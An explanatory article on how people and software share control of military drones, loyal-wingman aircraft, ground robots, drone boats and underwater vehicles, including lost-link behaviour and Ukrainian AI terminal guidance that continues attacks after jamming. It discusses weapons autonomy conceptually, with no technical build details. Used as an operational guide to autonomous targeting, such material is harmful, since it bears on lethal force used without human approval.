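# Human control of uncrewed and semi-autonomous military vehicles, including nuclear-powered ones

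## What does it mean to share control of a military vehicle with a machine?

Armed forces use aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles in which software does part of the work. It holds an aircraft on course, steers a patrol boat along its route, keeps a camera on a moving truck and, in some weapons, selects the target. People steer, supervise, approve, or only set the task. Human control of military vehicles is the division of this work between people and software, together with the authority to overrule the software. Use of such software is spreading. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a review of ten weapons by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, reported that nearly every country able to develop its own weapons on any scale was adding autonomous functions to its products.

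The operator is the person, aboard or at a distance, who directs, supervises or can stop a vehicle or one of its functions. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard, but a person may still be steering it from a trailer on another continent.

Some of these vehicles are nuclear-powered, which means that a reactor drives the propeller. Nuclear-armed vehicles carry nuclear weapons, whatever powers them. A bomber carrying nuclear bombs burns ordinary jet fuel, many nuclear-powered submarines carry only conventional torpedoes and missiles, and a ballistic-missile submarine may have both a reactor and nuclear warheads. The control problems also differ, since a reactor needs tending for months, while a weapon needs a decision about whether to use it at a particular moment.

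### The functions of a vehicle

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US civil aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own a function that a human used to do. This definition applies to individual functions, and a military vehicle has at least five: propulsion, steering and navigation, sensing, communication and, if it has any, weapons. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. In an ordinary car, for example, a computer meters the fuel while the driver steers by hand, and the car isn't considered autonomous.

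*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), for which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) built a dataset of 381 military systems, assesses autonomy by function for the same reason. Navigation software raises far fewer legal and ethical concerns than software that chooses targets, so a single rating for the whole vehicle would obscure an important difference. The human share of control can also change during a mission, as when a pilot uses the autopilot to reach the target area and then takes back control.

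### Steering, supervising and approving

In teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle continuously from a distance by watching video and moving a stick. Any delay in the link delays the steering, and if the link fails, the steering stops. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes when necessary, while software controls the vehicle from moment to moment.

Take a robot arm on the seabed that has to remove a nut from a bolt. A teleoperator makes every grip and twist by hand. A supervising operator puts the gripper on the nut once, records the position and gives the computer a short program: grasp, turn half a turn, pull. If the pull meets resistance the nut is still on, so the arm lets go, returns to its starting position and tries again. The operator watches and can grab the stick at any point. (There is a snag at that moment. The arm has moved and the stick has not, so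 the system must first bring the two back into line.)

A person and a computer can share control by working on a task at the same time, as when a pilot steers while software corrects for gusts. They can also trade control, with one handing the whole task to the other, as when a pilot switches on an autopilot.

A supervisor's job is to plan, program, monitor, diagnose faults, intervene and learn from what happened, though for long stretches they may only monitor. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation leaves operators with very high responsibility and "very little to do".

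For single actions, above all for firing a weapon, military writers use three phrases about a loop:

- **In the loop:** the software waits until the operator approves each action.
- **On the loop:** the software goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action.
- **Out of the loop:** the operator takes no part once the system is active.

If the operator does not respond because they are asleep, swamped with other alarms, or cut off by jamming, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but a weapon with a human on the loop does. Even when the human is out of the loop, somebody has chosen when and where to switch the weapon on. Some systems move between these arrangements as the mission, the surroundings or the legal constraints change, which SIPRI calls "sliding autonomy".

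The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" only make sense when applied to a specific function, because the same crew can be in the loop for the missiles and out of it for the engine.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers wanted a finer scale than three phrases, and the one they use most came from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere were learning to control remote submersibles, particularly their arms and sensors, with computer help. Its ten-level scale describes the ways a person and a computer can divide a decision. The best-known wording, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), is roughly as follows.

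| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
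| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

At levels 1 to 5 nothing happens without a person, so the operator is in the loop. Level 6 is the clearest case of being on the loop, but the operator's control depends heavily on how long the "limited time" for a veto is, and windows of two seconds and two minutes both count as level 6. From level 7 upward the operator can no longer prevent the action. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards, which may be enough to stop the next shot.

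The scale has one dimension, and a task usually has several steps. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

1. **Information acquisition:** collecting data, for instance by sweeping a sonar across the seabed.
2. **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean, such as which echoes look like mines.
3. **Decision:** choosing what to do about them.
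4. **Action:** doing it, for example by laying a charge beside the mine.

A navy could automate the sweep and the sorting of echoes almost completely, keep the decision at level 4 or 5, and let a small vehicle place the charge by itself. The model is meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues think the choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as in this example, where the sonar operator now checks a list instead of searching for mines.

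SIPRI uses a simpler sequence of sense, decide and act. The four-stage model splits "sense" in two, which helps because software can collect a perfect picture and still misread it in ways no human would. SIPRI describes an experiment, published in 2014, in which changes invisible to the human eye led image-recognition software to label a lion as a library. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but the split is useful whatever the error rate. An officer who approves an attack because software has labelled the target a tank makes the decision but relies on the software for the identification.

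Neither model predicts very well how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants and similar settings, agree with another researcher that models of types and levels "may not be descriptive of operator behavior in complex systems", and that the models' predictions often differ from what people do in real systems. The scale and the stages are better used to describe who does what, and they don't determine who should do it.

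### Two armed machines, scored by function

A remotely piloted armed aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, is the familiar military drone. Most armed uncrewed aircraft have remote pilots, supported by sensor operators and data analysts, according to Defence Procurement International's *Autonomous Decision-Making*. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The one scored here, like the Israeli Harpy, detects radar signals and homes in on a radar whose signal matches one of its stored types. The scores use the ten-level scale and are rough estimates for a generic machine of each kind, so particular models will differ.

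| Function | Remotely piloted armed aircraft | Radar-hunting loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 7: software runs the engine to the pilot's settings and displays its state | 10: software runs the engine from launch to impact |
| Steering and navigation | 1 when the pilot flies by hand; 7 when the autopilot follows waypoints | 10: flies to a preset area and circles there |
| Sensing | 1 for where to look and what an object is; 7 for keeping a chosen object in view | 10: compares signals with stored radar types |
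| Communication | 7: equipment maintains the link and reports its quality | No link needed after launch |
| Weapons | 1: people choose the target and fire | 10: dives on a matching signal |

If someone calls the aircraft autonomous because it can fly a route on its own, listeners may think that it also picks its targets. If someone says it isn't autonomous because people fire the missiles, listeners may think that a pilot flies it by hand for the whole flight. Averaging its scores in the table is worse, because the result is a little under 5 (taking midpoints where a row has two scores), and none of its functions in the table works the way level 5 describes. At that level, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.

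"Autonomous" seems to fit the munition better, since nearly every row is a 10. But manufacturers also build loitering munitions with a camera and a data link, so that an operator can see the target and approve the dive. In that version, the weapons row drops from 10 to 5, while propulsion and navigation can stay nearly the same. The two versions could look alike from the ground and be marketed together, but they differ in whether a person approves the attack, which is what most people asking about autonomy want to know.

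A high score also does not mean that a device is sophisticated. The scale measures how little control a person has at the moment of action, and a very simple device can leave a person with none. A landmine, SIPRI's example of the simplest kind of control system, detonates if the weight on it falls within a certain range, and it scores 10 on the weapons row. The munition's kind of targeting is not new either. According to SIPRI, technology for acquiring targets autonomously has existed since the 1970s, though in 2017 SIPRI found that its performance still declined quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Radars suit this technology because they emit a distinctive signal.

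The aircraft and the munition differ in which of the four stages involve people. In the aircraft, people do most of the analysis and make all the decisions, and automation returns in the action stage, when a guided missile steers itself towards the spot the crew has marked. In the munition, software carries out all four stages in flight. People chose the area, the time and the types of radar to attack before launch. Those choices may have been careful, but if an unexpected radar of a matching type switches on during the flight, no operator can judge whether to attack it.

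### The dispute over "autonomous"

People who work on these machines have argued about the word "autonomy" for decades, partly because they use it for different things. SIPRI identifies three meanings: how much a human commands the machine, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which functions it performs by itself. A landmine is extremely autonomous in the first sense because it acts without human command, but barely autonomous in the second because its decision-making is so simple.

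On the function-by-function view, an air force can fully automate navigation without automating targeting at all. Much public writing instead treats autonomy as a single progression. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, suggested in 2014 that the Predator and Reaper could be seen as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

Others would drop the vocabulary altogether. According to SIPRI, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. The board objected that talk of levels distracts from the human part of the system, since people supervise every such machine to some degree. That is a very loose use of "supervise" for a munition with no data link. The researchers Stensson and Jansson, whom SIPRI also cites, go further and argue that machines cannot be autonomous at all, because the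 word implies qualities that technology cannot have.

The most recent contribution, *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026), is more practical. The essay, published by the US National Defense University but giving its authors' own views, argues that loose terms hide who or what made a decision, and it separates three kinds of system. An automatic system, such as a mine, carries out set functions in response to defined inputs. A remote system leaves navigation, targeting and attack to a person at a distance, even if software helps with stabilisation, waypoints or target tracking. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings and selects actions towards a goal without direct human control at that moment, and can respond in ways nobody programmed in advance.

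The essay argues that mislabelling a vehicle is dangerous in both directions. If planners hear "autonomous" about a vehicle that depends on a remote pilot, they may send it into heavy jamming and lose it. If they hear "remotely operated" about a vehicle that can select targets itself, they may overlook that it could attack something on its own. After a bad strike, a vague label makes it hard to establish whether the operator, a fixed rule or adaptive software made the choice, and so hard to hold anyone accountable. The essay cites no actual operation in which a wrong word led to a wrong decision, so its argument rests on plausibility. The argument seems good even for readers sceptical of terminology debates, because a hurried briefing could be enough to cause the jamming mistake.

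Their categories are harder to apply to the radar-hunting munition. It follows fixed rules, so by their definitions it is automatic, like the mine. But the United States defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and the munition does that. A 2017 British definition, which SIPRI quotes alongside the American one, requires a machine to be capable of understanding "higher-level" intent, which the munition cannot do. Two officials could therefore agree on how the munition works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

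Annett and colleagues recommend a standard military lexicon, which would help if allies adopted the same one. They also recommend that technical documents and briefings specify which subsystems are automatic, remotely controlled or autonomous, instead of applying one label to the whole platform. The second proposal looks stronger because it works even while definitions are disputed. Whatever term the lexicon uses, the commander mainly needs to know that the munition attacks radars that match its target profile without human approval.

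### Is it a "team"?

In human-machine teaming, a term popular with defence planners, people and partly autonomous machines divide a task and adjust to each other. The usual example is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter under the pilot's direction. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the London defence institute RUSI, presents such teams as a way to help British and American forces offset their adversaries' advantages. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue that the term should also cover software that is not part of a physical machine, such as programs that pick out objects in surveillance images for human analysts.

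Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes an imagined mission in which a formation of F-35A fighters and several uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bats set out to suppress enemy air defences. The Ghost Bats keep formation, search with their sensors and classify what they detect. When a new threat appears, their software recommends a different formation and different sensor tasks. The mission commander, who flies in one of the F-35As, weighs this recommendation against the aims of the mission, adds constraints and lets the Ghost Bats make small manoeuvres by themselves, but keeps the authority over lethal force. On the ten-level scale, the recommendation is at level 4 and the manoeuvres that follow are at about level 7. Control is divided neatly here, but the commander in this invented scenario has time to think.

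The objection to the word "team" is that it credits the machine with responsibilities it cannot bear. A human wingman can refuse an unlawful order, explain to an inquiry what he believed he saw, and go to prison. Software can do none of this in any sense that matters to a court. It may produce a log or even an explanation, but it cannot be held responsible for either. Nurkin and Siegel define teaming as a relationship of four "equally important" elements (humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces between them), and they say that the machine holds "a degree of agency". That is a defensible description of how the work gets done, and both authors want people to stay at the centre. But it would be wrong as a description of who answers for the result, because only the humans can be held to account. Visser places responsibility and accountability with commanders, as part of their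 authority, and nothing in the Ghost Bat scenario transfers either to the aircraft.

Designers still have a fair reason to keep the word "team". It reminds them that an uncrewed aircraft that flies well but confuses its pilot is badly designed, a fault that a specification of the aircraft alone could miss. The word becomes a problem in incident reports, where "the team engaged the target" leaves out whether a pilot approved the attack, failed to veto it, or learned of it afterwards.

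## How is control divided in the vehicles that armed forces use now?

An operator can steer a vehicle remotely only while a link carries pictures to the operator and commands to the vehicle. How control is divided in an armed aircraft, a ground robot, a drone boat or a small underwater vehicle depends mostly on how good that link is and, to a lesser extent, on how hard the surroundings are to move through. A crew in Nevada can watch live video from an aircraft on the other side of the world, while a submarine's crew may hear nothing for hours from a vehicle they launched through a torpedo tube.

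### What the link allows

Radio through air or space can carry live video, so it allows continuous control, though with some delay. A signal that goes up to a high-orbit communications satellite and back down travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes a quarter of a second. The command and the returning video each make this trip, and compressing the video adds more time, so a pilot may see the effect of moving the stick a second or more later. This delay can cause a crash just above a runway, though it hardly matters at cruising height.

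Seawater absorbs radio waves. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French institute Ifri, explains that very low frequencies (3 to 30 kilohertz) reach only a few tens of metres down. Lower frequencies go deeper but need antennas from several kilometres to several thousand kilometres long, which no small vehicle can carry. Sound travels well in water, but at only about 1,500 metres a second, so a message and its reply over 10 kilometres take some 13 seconds. It also carries very little data. A modern underwater vehicle can classify a sonar contact with its own computer and send home a short text message about it, but a person can't steer the vehicle using such messages. A cable solves the problem for vehicles that can work while tethered.

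Jamming can suddenly cut an operator's radio link to a vehicle. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the vehicle receives on, and the strength of the noise at the vehicle is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the jammer. When a drone closes from 1,000 metres to 100 metres from a truck with a jammer on its roof, it receives the noise 100 times as strongly, while the signal from its pilot, several kilometres behind, gets no stronger. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact.

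### In the air: a crew for one aircraft, or tasks for several

The MQ-9 Reaper needs many people on the ground. Its pilot flies it and releases the weapons, a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser, and intelligence staff study the video. The US Air Force usually divides a mission between two crews. One sits near the runway and handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which avoids the delay of a satellite link. Newer equipment can also automate both. Once the aircraft is in the air, a second crew, often in the United States, takes over by satellite.

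On the way to the target area, the autopilot follows waypoints, which the pilot changes as needed. During the search, the sensor operator decides where to look, and people identify what the sensors show. In an attack with a laser-guided missile, the pilot fires after receiving clearance, and the sensor operator holds the laser spot on the target until the missile arrives. The crew can still intervene after launch. If a child walks into view, the sensor operator can steer the missile to empty ground by moving the spot there, if there is enough time.

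This arrangement uses a whole crew for one aircraft. A fighter pilot cannot also fly a second aircraft by hand, so the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the American version of the loyal wingman, have to fly themselves. The pilot, or a controller elsewhere, gives them tasks. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) describes demonstrations in which pilots exchanged data with CCA prototypes through handheld tablets. It also warns that the data links are vulnerable and that a 14-inch screen can show only a limited amount of the data the aircraft collect.

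The first live missile shot gives some idea of how an attack would work. On 15 July 2026, a YFQ-44A prototype built by Anduril took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target that existed only as data. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an investors' article that relies on Air & Space Forces Magazine for the test, reports that Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. It adds that the Air Force always leaves the authority to release weapons with a human operator. Human authorisation puts the firing at level 5 or below on the ten-level scale. The published account doesn't explain how the operator checked the target data, and checking a simulated target over the Mojave Desert would not have been very difficult.

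In June, before that shot, the Air Force ordered production of both Anduril's FQ-44A and its competitor, General Atomics' FQ-42A, and said it could buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). By September the target was at least 500 in service by 2032. One prototype had crashed earlier in the year, which temporarily interrupted testing of its type, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). On 2 December, Singsit reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) that a YFQ-42 had since launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay.

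The Air Force is buying the software that flies these aircraft separately from the aircraft. Military Times reported that three companies are competing in six-month rounds and that the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force had already moved government-owned autonomy software between the two prototypes. A software update could therefore give the pilot more or less to do even if the airframe stays the same, so a description of how control is divided in the FQ-44A will need to specify the software version.

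### On land: the driver stays

A ground robot is usually harder to control than an aircraft, although it moves far more slowly. Hills, walls and trees block its radio signal, sometimes within a few hundred metres. Its software has to distinguish a fence from tall grass that it can drive through, and detect ditches that its sensors may not reveal until the wheels are nearly in them. An aircraft at 6,000 metres has none of these problems. People therefore still do much of the driving by teleoperation, though they can't feel the vehicle tilt.

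The THeMIS, an Estonian tracked carrier about the size of a small car, is typical of the machines that armies use to take supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Soldiers load it, an operator drives it using a camera, and soldiers at the other end unload it. On easy ground, the operator can give it waypoints and watch. If it carries a machine gun, a person aims and fires. When the US Army tested robotic combat vehicles in Colorado in 2020, it put the operators inside modified Bradley armoured vehicles and gave each robot two of them, one to drive and one to run the sensors and weapon. This didn't reduce the number of crew, but it moved them out of the vehicle most likely to meet the enemy first.

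Software is getting better at driving over rough ground. Vehicles in RACER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, have crossed such ground at speed without a person steering. Still, Furgolle finds that many of the air, sea and land drones in the war in Ukraine remain remotely piloted, operated or supervised, and takes this as a sign that military autonomy is at an early stage. Since that war has also brought more uncrewed vehicles into use than any other, the number in use is a poor guide to how autonomous they are.

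### On the surface: small boats with pilots, larger ones with routes

Uncrewed vehicles are easier to control on the open sea, which is flat and has few obstacles. A boat can also carry a satellite terminal, which it needs beyond a few tens of kilometres from a shore antenna because the curve of the Earth blocks the line of sight to a low boat.

Ukraine's Magura boats are explosive craft that Furgolle classes as remotely operated. A crew puts the boat in the water and sets it on course. The operator can leave a long approach largely to the autopilot, then looks for a ship through the boat's camera and steers into it. A boat that hits is destroyed, so it has no recovery phase. Control is divided much as it is in the Reaper, with software handling the routine travel and a person carrying out the attack. The difference is that a Magura operator who loses the camera picture has little chance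 of surprising the ship on a second approach a minute later.

Larger vessels have more time to react, but also more to collide with. In 2020 and 2021, two converted supply ships from a Pentagon project called Ghost Fleet Overlord each travelled more than 4,000 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, almost entirely under software control. People set the route and could take over. On such a voyage, the software mainly has to keep the ship clear of others under the same collision rules that human officers follow. Officers on other ships will expect it to give way when those rules require it.

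The control room can also be far from the vehicles. Holloway (2025) reports in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* that the US 6th Fleet, in Naples, controlled uncrewed vehicles off the coast of Portugal in April 2025. The Navy engineers who built the system said the trial validated one operator's ability to manage several air, surface and underwater vehicles. Their account supports the claim that the link and the software worked, but it doesn't give the number of vehicles or any measure of the operator's performance, so it doesn't show how many vehicles one person can usefully supervise.

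### Underwater: decisions made before launch

Operators cannot steer an untethered vehicle deep underwater, so they have almost no control over it during a dive. Furgolle describes autonomous underwater vehicles as still largely pre-programmed. They can avoid obstacles and adjust a route, but only within limits set beforehand. The software therefore decides little, and the people who wrote the mission plan, perhaps a day earlier, make most of the choices.

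The US Navy's Yellow Moray is a version of the REMUS 600, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle more than 4 metres long. The nuclear-powered submarine USS Delaware launches it through a torpedo tube. The vehicle then follows its plan, collects data, finds its way back to the submarine and drives into the tube. The last step caused the most trouble. Naval News' *US Navy Submarine Force Steps Up UUV Activities* reports how Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who commands the US submarine force, described the trials at a conference in May 2025. Operators in American waters had difficulty getting the vehicle back, so the Navy rewrote the procedures and redesigned the operators' interface. In a Norwegian fjord, recovery succeeded after several attempts, but it failed on the next outing and a surface ship had to pick the vehicle up. Later, when a crane couldn't load the vehicle, divers worked out how to put it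 in through the tube.

The vehicle then made three successful sorties of six to ten hours each at a British test range. ON&T's *US Navy Highlights Breakthrough UUV Operations Using HII-Built Technologies*, which largely follows the manufacturer's account, also reports three sorties of that length and calls them the first use of a torpedo tube to launch and recover such a vehicle in support of a tactical mission. If these are the same sorties, "tactical mission" overstates the work done on a test range. They still show that the vehicle could complete the whole cycle without divers, which had been in doubt.

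People stay more closely involved when the task is delicate. Special forces divers working from USS New Mexico, another submarine of the same class, remotely operated an underwater vehicle that placed a device on the seabed. To prepare for missions that nobody controls, Gaucher's force has built an "underwater city", sent vehicles round it more than 70 times and compared each run with its plan. Operators can't correct a vehicle during such a dive, so they need to know beforehand how far it strays. The comparison is a sensible substitute for supervision, but it can reveal only the problems that the city contains.

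Extra-large vehicles have the same communication problem over longer distances. The Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, is about 26 metres long with its cargo section fitted, and it leaves from a pier. Boeing delivered the first one in December 2023. It runs on batteries, which a diesel generator recharges near the surface, where it can also raise a mast and use radio. An operator can then read its reports and send new orders, so control comes in short appointments with long silences between them. More appointments mean more supervision and more chances for an enemy to spot the mast. (Russia's Poseidon, a very large torpedo that reportedly has a reactor, wouldn't need to come up for air at all.)

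The table sets out the usual division for one vehicle of each kind.

| Phase | MQ-9 | CCA | Ground carrier | Magura boat | Yellow Moray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew near the runway flies or supervises take-off | Person orders take-off; software flies it | Soldiers load it and set it down | Crew puts it in the water | Submarine crew sends it out of a tube |
| Transit | Autopilot follows the pilot's waypoints | Software flies to the assigned task | Operator drives; waypoints on easy ground | Operator sets a course or steers | Software follows the plan |
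| Search or work | Crew aims the camera and identifies objects | Software handles sensors within the task | Operator watches through the camera | Operator looks for a ship | Software runs the sensors |
| Attack | Pilot fires; sensor operator guides the missile | Human operator authorises the shot | Operator fires, if it is armed | Operator steers into the target | None |
| Recovery | Runway crew lands it or supervises landing | Software lands it | Operator drives it back | None after a hit | Software drives it back into the tube |

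### When the link fails

Every vehicle that depends on radio must already have instructions on board for losing the link. A large aircraft such as the Reaper usually responds to a lost link as follows.

1. **Detect.** The aircraft's computer counts the seconds since the last valid signal. It ignores brief gaps, because links drop and recover all the time.
2. **Hold.** Once the count passes a limit, the aircraft keeps to a safe heading and height, or climbs to clear hills and improve reception, while its radios try to reconnect.
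3. **Loiter.** It flies to a preset point and circles there, at a height that keeps it away from other traffic.
4. **Return.** After a set time, or when fuel falls to a set reserve, it follows a preset route towards home, where the runway crew can try to pick it up on the direct radio link.
5. **Abort.** If nobody regains control, it flies to a preset place where a crash should hurt nobody, and comes down.

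On some missions, the instruction is instead to continue, so a surveillance aircraft might finish its route and bring its pictures home. The best choice depends on why the link failed, which the aircraft often can't determine. Circling makes sense if a satellite terminal has overheated and someone is restarting it, but not if the aircraft is over an air-defence battery that has just started jamming. Returning preserves the aircraft but may take it through airspace that has filled with other traffic, and if a jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft may be unable to find its way back.

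The crew and mission planners choose these points, times and routes before launch, within rules that commanders and airspace controllers set. While the link works, the crew updates them, because a return route that was safe at take-off may cross a mountain three hours later. Once the link is lost, the aircraft follows the last version. Its navigation then jumps to level 10 on the ten-level scale, although it is still carrying out the crew's decisions. Its weapons do not fire, because firing needs a command that can no longer reach the aircraft. A CCA's weapons should behave the same way if the Air Force's rule about human authorisation has no exceptions.

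A vehicle's plan for a lost link can also fail. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own MQ-9s over northern Afghanistan after the crew lost control of it and it headed for the border.

Other vehicles have different defaults for lost contact. A ground robot can stop, which is safe in a field but dangerous on a road under fire. A boat that stops will drift. An underwater vehicle is normally out of contact, so its plan uses other triggers, such as a missed rendezvous or a low battery, and often has it surface and transmit its position. That signal also helps an adversary who is nearby to find it. Furgolle recalls that Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone in 2016 in sight of the American ship working with it, and that Russian forces picked up a Magura stranded on the Crimean coast in 2023. He expects navies to add recovery or self-destruct devices, which will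 make the vehicles more expensive. Self-destruction is also a lost-link behaviour, but it cannot be undone if contact returns.

### Ukraine: a person picks the target, software finishes the attack

Most of the options on this list are useless for a small attack drone. The usual type in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. It carries explosives, flies for only minutes and isn't meant to come back. If the link fails 300 metres from a target, circling would use up the battery, and returning would mean abandoning the attack. The remaining option is to continue, but if the target is a moving truck, the drone needs software that can track it.

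The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, lets a drone continue an attack after losing contact with its pilot. 24tv.ua's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* describes its use on a ten-inch drone. The pilot flies towards the area, and can let the drone hold its own course, height and speed through patches of interference. Within a kilometre of the target, the pilot locks onto it in the video picture, and the drone then steers itself. While the link lasts, the pilot can still move the aiming point or correct the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps following the target, which can be moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and flies into it.

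The operator is in the loop when choosing the target, on the loop during the first part of the approach, and out of the loop once the link is lost. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and the scene around a target truck can change in that time. A Reaper's crew could still move the laser off the target, but an FPV pilot can divert the drone only if jamming hasn't cut the link. Terminal guidance therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed, but the operator can't call it off after losing the link. The operator still chooses the target, and the tradeoff isn't obviously bad even for bystanders when the drone would otherwise crash somewhere unplanned.

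The module is cheap, which explains much of its spread. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), relaying the French newspaper Le Monde, put its price at 50 to 100 dollars, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, and said that about 20 brigades were using it. Such drones were still rare in early 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that, by the analyst Kateryna Bondar's estimate, drones with AI guidance made up 0.5 percent of Ukraine's purchases, and that the military wanted to raise their share to at least half that year. Russia has followed a similar course. Developers of its Tyuvik drone say it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

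Ukrainian units also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control to the end. The drone unrolls a hair-thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that these made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight, reduces range and can snag. *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* quotes Yaroslav Azhniuk, the head of The Fourth Law, as saying that cable is also in short supply and that the shortage is pushing units towards autonomous guidance. He sells autonomous guidance, so his view of the market needs some discounting. But the National Guard's figures show that jamming need not lead to autonomy. A force can keep a human steering where cable is available and the target is close enough.

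### How often do guided drones hit?

The most quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in March 2025. It says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Breaking Defense's statement that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit matches these numbers, but it comes from the same analyst, so it should not count as a second measurement.

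Reports from units vary more. According to Інше ТВ, one unit's first ten test launches of the TFL-1 all hit, including those at targets in radio shadow. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which had used the module in combat, said that about half of 20 launches succeeded. Ten hits in 20 launches would fit a true success rate anywhere from roughly 27 to 73 percent. Half is far above the 10 to 20 percent that CSIS estimates for ordinary drones, but nobody has shown that the pilots, targets and jamming were comparable. The makers now claim that the module makes missions two to four times as effective. 24tv.ua points out that they have published no details of how they tested this.

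The best evidence from 2026 is a trial by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company needed two hits to pass. Six passed and were recommended for procurement, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET.

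The reports do not give the total number of hits, but under the rules the six companies that passed must have scored at least 12 between them, and the seventh can have scored no more than one, so the hit rate across the whole trial was between 57 and 90 percent. This is consistent with the CSIS estimate and, unlike the earlier figures, comes from a common scenario with a stated criterion. However, the companies brought their own products to a range, and the published scenario does not mention jamming, smoke, or other vehicles that the software might confuse with the target, so hit rates in combat are probably lower.

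It is also unclear whether a person or the drone picked the target in this trial. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) says the drone had to lock on by itself. If so, the trial tested more than the TFL-1 arrangement, in which a pilot locks on to the target. The ministry says a human makes the decision on use, which could mean choosing a particular vehicle or only deciding to launch.

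Ukraine has far larger numbers, but they are hit counts rather than hit rates. Its forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The count comes from a system that awards units points for each confirmed hit. The article doesn't give the number of launches, which a hit rate would require, or separate guided drones from the rest. The ministry's statement that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026 also lacks a launch figure. If units launched ten times as many of these drones, the guidance may not have improved at all.

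### From the last kilometre to the search area

Longer-range drones are now taking over part of the search as well. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting came into wide use on short-range FPVs in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. Ukrainian crews can launch hundreds of Hornets, a type of middle strike drone, towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away, where software finds Russian military targets and directs the drones onto them, as the Janes weapons expert Nick Brown explains in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026).

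On that description, people choose an area and a kind of target, and software chooses the individual truck. The Hornet therefore divides control differently from the TFL-1, though news reports call both "AI-guided". It is more like the radar-hunting munition in the first section, except that it compares camera images, in which military and civilian trucks can look much alike. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary even in the medium term. He says a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He would have the operator guide the system to the target's area and let it search only there.

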